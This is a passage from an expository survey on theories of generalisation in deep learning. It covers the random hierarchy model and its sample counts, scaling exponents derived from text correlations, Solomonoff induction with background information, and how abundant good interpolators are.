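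A referee of their paper objected that any helpful feature of the data can be redescribed as a restriction on the functions that the network effectively uses. For example, if training favours small norms, the network effectively uses a smaller family of functions than it can represent. But this restriction comes from the network and its training, and it may help on one dataset and not on another. Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the restriction requires an experiment that changes the data and keeps the network the same.

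Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, include natural data among ten open directions for the field. They suspect that networks often learn from a small set of data statistics, and ask which statistics these are and whether they differ between models or stages of training. Some people say the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, but Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both.

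### Functions built from small parts

One candidate for the missing structure is *compositional sparsity*, an idea that Tomaso Poggio and colleagues at MIT have developed. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. Each step combines only two values, although the whole function depends on all eight inputs.

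Poggio and colleagues proved that deep networks can represent such functions with relatively few units. To approximate a general function of d variables with r derivatives to within ε, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) units. If the function is a binary tree of two-variable functions, a deep network of the same shape needs only about (d − 1)ε^(−2/r). With d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is 700 units instead of 100 million.

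A network with fewer units also needs fewer examples in principle, and later work derived sample sizes that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. These results show that a good network exists and that the data would be enough to identify it, but not whether gradient training finds it. To study that, researchers need a task whose hierarchy they know exactly.

### The random hierarchy model

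*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *random hierarchy model* for this purpose. It is a family of artificial classification tasks in which each class expands into high-level features, each of these into lower-level ones, and so on. In a picture, the features might be a face, then its eyes and mouth, then edges.

Suppose there are 8 classes and 3 levels, with 8 symbols at each level, and every class or symbol can expand into 4 different pairs of symbols from the level below.

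1. Before generating any data, we draw the rules at random. Each class gets 4 pairs of top-level symbols, each top-level symbol gets 4 pairs of middle-level symbols, and each middle-level symbol gets 4 pairs of bottom-level symbols. No pair has two parents, so a pair always identifies the symbol it came from.
2. To generate an example, we pick a class and replace it with one of its 4 pairs, chosen at random.
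3. We replace each of these 2 symbols with one of its own 4 pairs, which gives 4 symbols.
4. We do the same once more, which gives a string of 8 bottom-level symbols. The network receives this string and its class, but none of the symbols in between.

Pairs with the same parent are *synonyms*. Swapping one for another never changes the class.

Generating a string takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among 4 options, so each class has 4⁷ = 16,384 strings, and the 8 classes together have 131,072. There are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible strings of this length, so only one in 128 is valid. Counting pairs gives the same fraction. The rules use 32 of the 64 possible pairs at each level, so each of the 7 pairs in the tree halves the number of valid strings, and 2⁷ = 128.

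In general, with n_c classes, m expansions per symbol, s symbols in each expansion and L levels, each string has d = s^L symbols. The number of valid strings is n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with d.

### Why about n_c × m^L examples are enough

Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn the task from about n_c × m^L examples. In our case this is 8 × 4³ = 512, or one in 256 of the valid strings. Their explanation is that a learner can identify synonyms by counting how often each pair appears with each class.

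The first two symbols of the string are chosen at random from the 4 pairs their parent can produce, regardless of the class. Within any given class, synonyms therefore occur equally often. Pairs with different parents usually have different frequencies, because the rules are random. With enough data, a learner can use these frequencies to sort the 32 pairs into 8 groups of synonyms.

How much data is enough depends on the size of the real differences compared with the sampling noise.

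1. Starting from one class, it takes 3 choices among 4 options to reach the first pair of the string, so there are 4³ = 64 routes. They lead to 32 pairs, an average of 2 routes per pair.
2. Because the rules are random, the actual number of routes to a pair varies by about √2 around this average, or about 71 percent of it. This is the signal.
3. A training set of P examples contains on average P/(8 × 32) = P/256 examples of a given pair in a given class. Such a count fluctuates by about its own square root, so the relative noise is 1/√(P/256).
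4. The noise falls to the level of the signal when P/256 = 2, which gives P = 512.

In general, for a vocabulary of v symbols, the signal is 1/√(m^L/(mv)) and the noise is 1/√(P/(n_c mv)). Setting them equal gives P = n_c × m^L, which does not depend on v. The derivation treats the routes as independent, but a fuller calculation gives the same result when m and n_c are large. Because m is only 4 here, 512 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

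Once the learner has identified the synonyms, it can replace each pair with its parent. This shortens the string from 8 symbols to 4 and leaves a two-level task, which needs only 8 × 4² = 128 examples. The last level needs 32. Since the first step needs the most examples, a training set large enough for it is large enough for the others.

The experiments match this account. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the task has levels, and recorded the smallest training set that brought test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. For tasks that, like our example, use pairs and have as many classes as symbols, this size followed n_c × m^L as they varied the vocabulary, the number of expansions and the depth. They also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the networks' internal activations changed. The networks became insensitive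 to the swaps at the same training set size as they learned the task.

When m = 4 and symbols are grouped in pairs, m^L equals d², where d is the length of the string, so doubling the length quadruples the number of examples needed. For strings of 16 symbols, about 2,048 examples are enough, out of about 8.6 billion valid strings.

This result holds even when the inputs fill the whole input space. If we give each symbol 8 expansions instead of 4, the rules use all 64 pairs and all 16,777,216 strings are valid. The formula then gives 4,096 examples. The target also isn't smooth, because the label still depends on all 8 symbols and changing one can change the class.

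### Shallow networks and missing correlations

Shallow networks did much worse. In the smallest hierarchies, with two levels, two-layer fully connected networks needed a training set proportional to the total number of valid strings. If this holds for deeper hierarchies, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the string. Deep networks had the same problem when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in the *lazy regime*, in which the weights hardly change and the network keeps the features it started with.

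A likely reason is that these methods have to compare strings more or less as a whole. Overall similarity is a poor guide to class, because strings of the same class may share no symbols and strings of different classes may differ in only one. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can find the synonyms in a single pair, but such a network has no further layers in which to repeat the step.

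They then removed the correlations that the counting argument relies on. In the altered tasks, the rules spread every pair evenly over the classes, so no single pair gave any information about the label. The tasks kept their hierarchy, and the networks were the same deep convolutional ones as before. Even when the networks trained on over 90 percent of all the strings, their test error stayed close to chance, especially with more than two symbols.

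This is the kind of experiment needed to address the referee's objection. Both cases use the same network and training procedure, and therefore share any bias towards some functions over others, so whether learning succeeds depends only on the data.

The experiment also counts against compositional sparsity as a full explanation. With two classes, two symbols and two expansions, the altered task is parity, the rule that Mingard's simplified network failed on. The parity of eight bits can be computed by combining them in pairs, so it is as compositionally sparse as a function can be. A deep network can represent it easily, but the gradient gives no indication of which part to learn first. For gradient training to learn a target this way, the target needs simple parts that each correlate with the label before the network has learned the rest.

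### Proofs that gradient training works

The 2023 paper proved the key step only for a simplified two-layer network that sees one part of the string and has its weights updated once. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole hierarchy. It needs about m^L examples, up to a small correction in the exponent, and a polynomial number of gradient steps.

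Their proof covers training one layer at a time, starting with the layer next to the input. It requires the lower-level parts to correlate with the label, as in the counting argument. The layer being trained must also not overfit while the layers above it are untrained, and it must learn features that those layers can use. It is enough for these features to give synonyms nearly the same representation. They need not match the true rules, which the data do not fully determine.

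Ren and colleagues assume that the network's design matches the tree, with the right number of layers and filters that each cover exactly one group of symbols. The rules must satisfy a mild condition that excludes degenerate cases such as parity, but they need not be random. In practice, people train all layers together and don't know the tree in advance. The other half of the original conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, remains unproved.

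In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely proves a similar result for residual networks and a broader class of hierarchies, some of which only very deep networks can express. In his setting, each input has many labels, and the harder labels are simple functions of the easier ones. The learner sees all the labels but isn't told which are easy, whereas in the random hierarchy model the intermediate symbols are hidden.

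The number of examples needed also depends on the learning method. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares learning from labels with two methods that use unlabelled strings. One predicts missing symbols, much as language models do. The other groups synonymous pairs of symbols, replaces each pair with its group's name, and predicts these names instead of the original symbols. The table applies the paper's formulas to our example and to a deeper version, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

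| What the learner predicts | Formula | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class | n_c × m^L | 512 | 8.4 million |
| Missing symbols | v × m^(L+1) | 2,048 | 33.6 million |
| Its own group names | v × m³ | 512 | 512 |

Each unresolved rule between a pair and the thing it helps to predict multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A learner that predicts its own group names always has the same small number of unresolved rules to work across, so depth no longer affects how many examples it needs. Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm, under assumptions that include some strings being invalid. In experiments, the number of examples grew as m^3.1 for the algorithm and m^2.9 for a neural network built on the same principle, close to the predicted m³. Neither learns the classes, which can't be inferred from unlabelled strings. The number of examples needed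 therefore depends on the learner as well as the data, which supports Simon and colleagues' view that a theory of data is not enough by itself.

### Predicting scaling exponents from text

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of text it trains on, a relationship called a *neural scaling law*. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as data is added. Simon and colleagues say that predicting such exponents from first principles would decisively test any theory of scaling laws.

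Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent from two statistics of the text. They borrow from the hierarchical models the idea that a learner can use a correlation only once it stands out from sampling noise, but they don't assume any particular hierarchy.

1. Tokens that are far apart are less strongly correlated. Suppose the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).
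2. In a training set of P tokens, the sampling noise in such a correlation is about P^(−1/2).
3. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance n* at which the two are equal, which gives n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).
4. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token that remains when one knows the previous n tokens, and suppose it approaches its limit as n^(−γ).
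5. If the model makes good use of all the context within n*, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. The loss therefore approaches its limit as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They tested this formula on TinyStories, which contains short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. Most long contexts occur only once, so they couldn't measure γ by counting and instead estimated H_n from the losses of well-trained models. Models with different designs gave consistent values.

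| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed exponent agrees with the prediction | for fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points | for fits to all 8 points |

The observed exponents come from a power law fitted to the lowest loss that any model reached at each amount of data. "Agrees" means that the 95 percent confidence interval of the fit overlaps the predicted range. The theory predicts that ten times as much data divides the part of the loss that can still fall by about 1.5 for TinyStories and 1.4 for WikiText. The two predicted ranges don't overlap, so the theory also predicts that the exponents differ between the datasets.

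A more detailed test uses the loss for predicting a token from the n tokens before it, plotted against the amount of training data. The curves for different n differ widely, but the theory predicts that they will coincide if the amount of data is rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ). For both datasets, they nearly did. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a wrong mechanism could produce the right exponent by luck but would be unlikely to align all the curves.

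Step 5 contains the main assumption about the network, which Cagnetta and colleagues checked for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories. The models' losses at those lengths approached their limits faster than the overall loss did. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, so the exponent reflects the data only for networks that learn well enough. The tests reached effective contexts of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. In WikiText, correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change with more data. Today's largest models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of over 100,000.

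### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

The derivation turns two power laws in text into a power law in the loss, and many theories of scaling laws also start from power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether power laws in the data are necessary for scaling laws. They trained small transformers on random walks over a network of 8,192 points with 53,292 random links. Each point has about 13 neighbours on average, and at each step the walk moves to one of the current point's neighbours with equal probability. The walks visit all points about equally often, and correlations along them decay exponentially, so these data contain no power laws.

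The loss still followed a power law. With model size fixed, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank as D^(−0.75), where D is the number of training tokens. An exponential fitted to the same curves had about 24 times the squared error.

Sampling error alone can produce a power law. To predict a random walk, a learner only has to estimate a table of transition probabilities. If it does so by counting, its loss approaches the limit as 1/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly than this, and nobody has yet explained their exponent.

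Barkeshli and colleagues then trained transformers on data progressively closer to real language. They started with sequences from a *bigram model*, in which each token depends only on the one before, then used text generated by one- and two-layer transformers, and finally real web text. The table shows the average exponents for two-layer transformers.

| Training data | Exponent for amount of data | Exponent for model size |
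|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a random network | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

A scaling law is therefore not evidence of power laws in the data. But the exponents do depend on the data, and the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts them. The two results are compatible. In a random walk, only the current point helps predict the next one, so a longer context brings no benefit. All the improvement comes from better use of a one-token context, and the theory for text assumes that this part of the loss is small.

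The exponents in the two papers are hard to compare directly. Barkeshli and colleagues fit the limit of the loss along with the exponent, and warn that leaving it out can more than halve the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale their curves by multiplying the loss by a power of n without first subtracting a limit, which treats the limit as negligible. Their test is still fair, because the theory equates H_n with the loss and they treat both alike. But 0.185 and 0.141 may describe only the range they tested. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents were sensitive to the range of points used, and that the random-walk results required careful tuning of the training settings.

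### Realism and refutation

Taken literally, the random hierarchy model is false for language and images. In the model, every string has a tree of the same shape, all expansions are equally likely, and no group of symbols has two possible parents. English sentences vary in structure, some words are far more common than others, and a phrase like "saw her duck" has two readings. The model's random rules also lack the smoothness that Batterman and Woodward consider central to images, so the two data-based accounts differ on which structure matters.

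*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) brings them closer by adding uninformative positions around the informative ones in the model, so that shifting a feature slightly leaves the label unchanged, as it usually does in a photograph. With s₀ uninformative positions for each informative one, networks that have separate filters at each position need (s₀ + 1)^L times as many examples. In our example, setting s₀ = 1 raises the number from 512 to 4,096. The networks became insensitive to shifts and to synonyms at the same training set size, which suggests that the counting argument still holds in at least this more realistic version of the model.

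A data model that is false in its details can still be useful if it makes predictions that could fail. The first attempt at such a prediction for real images was weak, because almost any result would have fitted some reasonable choice of parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, should require between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, assuming 3 levels and between 5 and 15 expansions per feature. That range is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or expansions for photographs, and with 4 levels the same formula gives between 6,000 and 500,000 examples.

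Favero describes a stronger test, in which one adds noise to an example and a diffusion model removes it. In the hierarchical model, the class of the restored example changes abruptly once the noise passes a certain level, while low-level features change gradually. Favero and his co-authors found this kind of transition in both real images and text. Its absence would have counted against a hierarchy of this kind. However, other hierarchical models would probably also produce such a transition, so it is not evidence for random rules or a fixed tree.

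## The view that generalisation rests on a universal bias toward short programs

Researchers found the hierarchies and fading correlations in text and images by studying existing data. People usually trust an assumption about new data because it worked on earlier data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this reasoning is circular, and that any learner that generalises must start with a bias that did not come from data. They propose a preference for short programs, where "short" depends on the information the learner already has.

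### Why past tasks cannot supply the bias

Suppose a learner faces N tasks in turn, each with n inputs and k labels, and sees the complete target function of every task it finishes. Real learners have less information because they see only samples. After m tasks, the learner has to predict the next target function.

We can treat a series of N tasks as one function that maps each task's position in the series to one of its kⁿ possible targets. Predicting the next target is then an ordinary learning problem with N inputs and kⁿ labels, so the basic no free lunch theorem applies. Of the k^((N−m)n) series that agree with the first m tasks, k^((N−m−1)n) have any given target next. With three-bit functions, for example, each task has 256 possible targets. After eight of ten tasks, 65,536 continuations remain, and each target comes next in 256 of them.

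Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to examine the reply that evolution gave people a suitable bias, which they then built into their software. Each creature in a vast population computes one function on the numbers 0 to 18 by instinct, and survives the day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. If the first generation contains all functions equally often, then after three days of selection only one surviving creature in 19 gets a new input right, which is chance level. Selection helps with new inputs only if the first generation already favoured some functions.

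### Two classes that pass the same test

We can't determine which bias to use by testing on held-out data either. In the earlier example with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, the training set mapped 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Suppose we hold back the third example and fit two classes of functions to the other two examples.

| | Straight lines | Cubics that begin x³ − 4x² |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the class | 361 | 361 |
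| The one that fits at 4 and 8 | x | x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 |
| Its prediction for 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Its prediction for 0 | 0 | 9 |

Both classes pass the test, but the two fitted functions differ at all 16 inputs outside the training set, including 0. The class of cubics looks rigged, because its first two terms come from a function built to fit the data. Requiring us to choose the class before seeing any data wouldn't tell us which class to choose. Straight lines do as badly when the target is the cubic as the cubics do when the target is f(x) = x.

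Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't work in general. A function that equals 0 for the integers 0 to 9 and 10 for larger inputs seems simple, but no polynomial of degree less than 10 matches it, because it is zero at ten inputs without being zero everywhere. Both this function and f(x) = x have short programs.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting sequences of bits that takes every possible program into account. The method runs random bits as a program on a *universal computer*, which can run any program. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the sequence x. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

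Random bits match a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs have the most influence. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a row of ten zeros. In Python, two lines of code can print zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a longer program with a counter. If the universal computer's language resembles Python, we would expect M to favour another zero.

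M is a weighted mixture of the predictions of all programs, which limits how much worse it can do than any one of them. A predictor's loss at each step is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If a program has weight w in the mixture, M(x) is at least w times the probability that the program gives to the sequence x, so M's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than the program's, however long x is. For example, if a 20-bit program predicts zeros with certainty, M's total loss on a million zeros is at most 20 bits, while a predictor that always gives each bit a 50 percent probability loses a million bits.

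The guarantee is weak against long programs. A specialised predictor that contains a million bits of background knowledge could beat M by up to a million bits.

### Adding background information

Ebtekar and colleagues address this by giving the computer a second input, q, which contains all the information the learner already has. For an AI system, q might include its installed software and a copy of the web. They call the computer and q together an *information vantage point*. M^q(x) is the probability that the output begins with x when the random program can also read q.

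A program now counts as short if it is short given access to q, so the preference for simplicity becomes a preference for what is *accessible*. The text of *Hamlet* is a long file, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a one-line command. Next year's share prices are not accessible, although some string of bits encodes them.

Now consider a rival predictor with code p, and let L stand for total loss on the sequence x. The main theorem is

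L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c,

where c depends only on the universal computer. The term I(p : x | q) is the *algorithmic mutual information* between p and x, defined here as the number of bits by which the loss of M^q on x would fall if q also contained p. The rival can therefore win only by as much information about the data as its code already contains beyond q, plus a constant.

The proof is short.

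1. If the learner had p as well as q, a short program could run the rival's code. The learner's loss would then be at most a constant higher than the rival's.
2. The rival therefore beats M^q by at most as much as this better-informed learner does, plus a constant.
3. The better-informed learner's advantage over M^q is, by definition, I(p : x | q).

Since step 3 is a definition, the bound is of little use until we know how hard it is to obtain a p that contains information about the data. A second theorem shows that if a program of r bits writes p using q and random bits, p contains on average at most about r bits of information about x. The chance of exceeding this by 20 bits or more is less than one in a million. So clever programming can make better use of information but can't create information about data that nobody has seen.

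This improves on bounds that depend on the length of the rival's code. Including a huge file of random numbers would make that code very long, but the file would contain almost no information about the data.

The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. On a sequence of coin tosses, M^q does no better than guessing, and neither does any other predictor that doesn't already contain the outcomes. The theorem also applies only to this kind of loss, which lets a predictor divide its probability between outcomes. If M^q has to choose 0 or 1 at each step, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time, while one of the two constant predictions, "always 0" or "always 1", is right at least half the time. That sequence is contrived and no program can generate it, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a modified bound may cover such cases. For now, though, the theorem does not directly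 bound error rates in classification.

### How closely AI systems match the ideal

No one can run M^q, so the theory is relevant to deep learning only if trained networks behave somewhat like M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that they do, including the experiments on simplicity bias by the Oxford group and by Goldblum and colleagues, but describe it as preliminary.

Proponents of this view also cite proofs that transformers can, in principle, carry out any computation if they write out intermediate steps. These proofs imply that a network can implement short programs, but they don't show that it is biased toward them.

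Results about networks' bias toward some functions over others are more relevant. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Small networks can encode small logical circuits, which are related to short programs but not the same thing. Under certain assumptions, Jacot linked the size of the smallest circuit that computes a function to a particular norm of a residual network's weights, but it is unclear whether training keeps this norm small.

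Language models can also learn from examples in their prompts, and some researchers argue that they do so by roughly following Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction on data generated by random programs. But by the no free lunch theorem, such training data do not determine how the network behaves on other inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that good predictions on those inputs must come partly from a bias the network had before training.

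This evidence makes a resemblance plausible, but much more limited biases would also favour narrow networks or repetitive sequences. Parity counts against a close match. It has a short program, so M would learn it with only a fixed number of bits of extra loss, but Mingard's simplified network failed on longer versions. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) suggests a general reason for such gaps. In systems less powerful than a universal computer, simplicity and probability are less closely connected, and some simple patterns are improbable.

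*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, because one can design a universal computer that runs only that predictor within given limits on time and program length. The claim that a network approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore empty until someone specifies the computer. Ebtekar and colleagues propose fixing one reference computer for everybody, which would give the claim content, but they don't report measuring current AI systems against that standard.

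### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers make the related claim that deep learning is a form of *program synthesis*, an automatic search for a program that explains the data. By a program they mean a procedure made of small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs, much like the compositionally sparse functions that Poggio and colleagues study. Because the claim is about what happens inside networks, a network that adds numbers with an algorithm would support it, but one that gives identical answers from a lookup table would not.

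The clearest example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these pairs and did badly on the others, but after much more training its test accuracy rose sharply to almost 100 percent. The researchers examined the weights and found that the network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by adding angles. In an image network, Olah and colleagues traced how a unit that responds to dog heads combines the outputs of units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

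These cases show that gradient training can find algorithms, but not that it usually does. In the addition task, a penalty on large weights drove the change from memorising to calculating, whereas image networks generalise reasonably well without such a penalty. Researchers have explained very few other networks as completely. Supporters reply that researchers may be studying networks at the wrong level, since a microprocessor running a video game would also look disorderly to someone who examined it one transistor at a time. That explains why evidence might be hard to find, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

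Under this hypothesis, deep learning also favours a different set of programs from Solomonoff induction, which ignores running time and gives weight to every short program, including generators of random-looking numbers. Gradient training will almost never find such a generator, because getting part of it right does not improve its predictions. If deep learning searches for programs, it must favour those it can build through gradual improvements. Nobody has yet explained how it finds them so efficiently, or defined what counts as a program in a network whose weights vary continuously.

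### The choice of language and the size of the constant

Neth points out that the prediction for the row of zeros depends on the computer. On another universal computer, "ten zeros, then ones" could have the shorter program, and the predictor would predict a one. The usual reply is that the choice of computer matters only up to a constant, so with enough data the predictions almost surely converge. But this doesn't help with short sequences, because for any fixed length one can choose a universal computer that gives M practically any set of probabilities.

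Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They answer that a learner's language is part of its circumstances. If q contains Python, a program needs only a short pointer to use it. The reference computer that reads q still affects the constant c, so they suggest agreeing on a minimal computer designed to keep c small.

This is a good answer for large datasets. A constant of 1,000 bits would make no noticeable difference to a model that predicts trillions of tokens, but it would far exceed the roughly 81 bits in the full table of labels for the problem with 19 inputs. For that problem, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that someone with our background could pick f(x) = x after the first example, but would need information equivalent to all three examples to pick the cubic. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about our background, not on the theorem.

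### An ideal that nobody can compute

In 1963, Hilary Putnam published an argument which implies that no computable predictor can match every computable rival. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step, while a rival that follows the same construction has no loss. Any practical substitute for M^q therefore lacks its guarantee.

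Ebtekar and colleagues concede this and present M^q as an ideal for unlimited computing power. They also describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives a fraction 2^(−n) of the time to those that begin with a given n-bit string. It can compete with any short, fast program, but the slowdown grows exponentially with that program's length. For a program of only 100 bits, the slowdown is a factor of about 10³⁰. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data to other work.

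Neth argues that anyone who relies on computable approximations can't also rely on convergence, which is the usual reply about language. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different sequences, so they may disagree forever even with unlimited shared data. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Neth among the critics but don't answer this dilemma directly. Their approach avoids part of it, because they use the vantage point instead of convergence to deal with language, but it still leaves open which approximation to use.

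Sterkenburg, writing six months earlier about the plain version, denies that Solomonoff induction justifies a preference for simplicity. Its guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis in a very large class some weight. Any computable way of assigning the weights gives a predictor with the same guarantee, so the proof does not depend on favouring simplicity. He also rejects a more modest defence, that a method is justified if it succeeds whenever any available method does, because the universal predictor is not itself an available method. He recommends asking instead which bias a given learner has and what data it suits.

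Ebtekar and colleagues offer a version of the modest defence. They claim only that no predictor we could realistically build would do much better than M^q, not that the world must have patterns. This argument doesn't appeal to past success, although it assumes that engineers are computable processes. But an engineer has to choose between computable learners, and a limit on how far any of them could beat M^q doesn't show which one comes closer to it.

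## Whether most networks that fit the training data generalise

A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit the same training set exactly. We can study the bias of real networks, without comparing them to an ideal predictor, by asking what share of these settings also do well on new examples. Wilson suggests that the settings that generalise vastly outnumber the others.

### Three ways to count interpolators

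Whether most networks that fit the training data generalise depends on how one counts them. If every function counts equally, the no free lunch theorem implies that, for binary labels, the functions that fit a training set are wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average.

If every setting of a neural network's weights is equally likely, a function is more likely the more settings compute it. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with functions described by strings of bits, in which everything after an end marker is ignored. Functions with short descriptions are then the most likely, as with the random programs in Solomonoff induction. A function whose description takes 100 bits, including the marker, appears in 2⁹⁰⁰ of the possible 1,000-bit strings, while one that needs all 1,000 bits appears in only one. A neural network's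 prior over functions is uneven for a similar reason.

The claim that most interpolators (networks that fit the training data) generalise is false if we count functions, but may be true if we count weight settings. We can't tell from either count alone which interpolators training will find, because gradient training follows a path from its starting weights and may reach some interpolators much more often than their share of the weight settings would suggest.

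### The typical interpolator

Uniform convergence bounds have to hold for the worst function that training might return. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also used reasoning from statistical physics to study the typical function instead. The molecules of a gas could all gather in one corner of a room, but almost every possible arrangement spreads them evenly, so physicists calculate the typical arrangement and ignore the exceptions.

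Suppose a model has N weights and n training examples. The volume of weight settings with an error close to ε is roughly proportional to e^(N s(ε)), where s(ε) is the *entropy* per weight. Each setting fits all the examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Settings with a high error are usually far more numerous, but a much smaller share of them fits the data. The product of the two factors peaks at some error ε*. In a model with 784 weights, an error level whose exponent is lower by 0.1 per weight is e⁷⁸, or about 10³⁴, times rarer among the settings that fit the data. Nearly all interpolators therefore have an error close to ε*, although this argument averages over training sets and is only a rough guide.

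In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020), Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney measured the typical error on real images. They used linear classifiers with one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and drew 10,000 at random from all those that fit the training set, with every direction of the weights equally likely. With 350 training images of zeros and ones from MNIST, nearly all of these classifiers were at least 95 percent accurate on new images. When the task was to tell shirts from trousers, about 60 percent reached 95 percent accuracy, and nearly all reached 92 percent.

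Very bad interpolators also exist. Theisen and colleagues found them by adding up to 433 misleading examples to the 350 real ones and training a classifier to fit them all. The resulting classifier fitted every real example, but its accuracy on new images was close to zero. A worst-case guarantee must cover this classifier, even though random sampling would practically never produce it.

They found the same pattern in two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. As they added hidden units and training examples in proportion, the errors of the interpolators clustered more tightly around one value. They conjectured that this happens under quite general conditions.

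### Strong and weak signals

In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) proved this conjecture for linear classifiers on two kinds of synthetic data, when there are few enough examples per weight. They also found that the typical interpolator can generalise poorly.

In one of their models, each of the two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The centres of the clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, each √λ from it, where λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. A linear classifier's error then depends only on λ and the classifier's *overlap*, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the line through the two centres.

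With d = 3,000, λ = 1 and 300 training examples, solving Chen and El Alaoui's equations gives the typical interpolator an overlap of about 0.07 and therefore an error of about 47 percent. A classifier that used the true line would have an error of 16 percent. Even averaging the training inputs, with signs reversed for one class, gives an overlap of about 0.30 and an error of 38 percent.

In their simulations with these values of d and λ, gradient descent and a method that picks the interpolator best aligned with the average example both beat the typical interpolator at every training set size they tried, from 30 to 3,000. Only an exponentially small share of interpolators does as well as either method, so in this setting training finds good interpolators even though they are extremely rare. The difference shrinks as the number of examples per weight grows.

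The strength of the signal largely explains why the two papers reach different conclusions. In 3,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.018 with the true line, in the right or the wrong direction. The classifier's output for a new input is the sum of a signal, equal to the overlap times √λ, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. When λ = 1, the signal is about 0.018. Directions that point slightly the right way then fit the training set almost as often as directions that point slightly the wrong way, so fitting it reveals little about the signal.

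With λ = 3,000, the signal part is about 1, as large as the noise. A direction that points the wrong way now misclassifies most of the training examples, so nearly all the directions that fit must point the right way. For this case, Theisen and colleagues assumed that all pairs of inputs have the same correlation ρ after the signs of one class are reversed, and derived a typical error of (1 − ρ)/(nρ). Here ρ is about 1/2, so 300 examples give an error of about 0.3 percent. With λ = 1, the formula gives an impossible error of 1,000 percent, because the random noise is then much larger than the common correlation. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the equal-correlation assumption holds only if the distance between the centres grows with the dimension.

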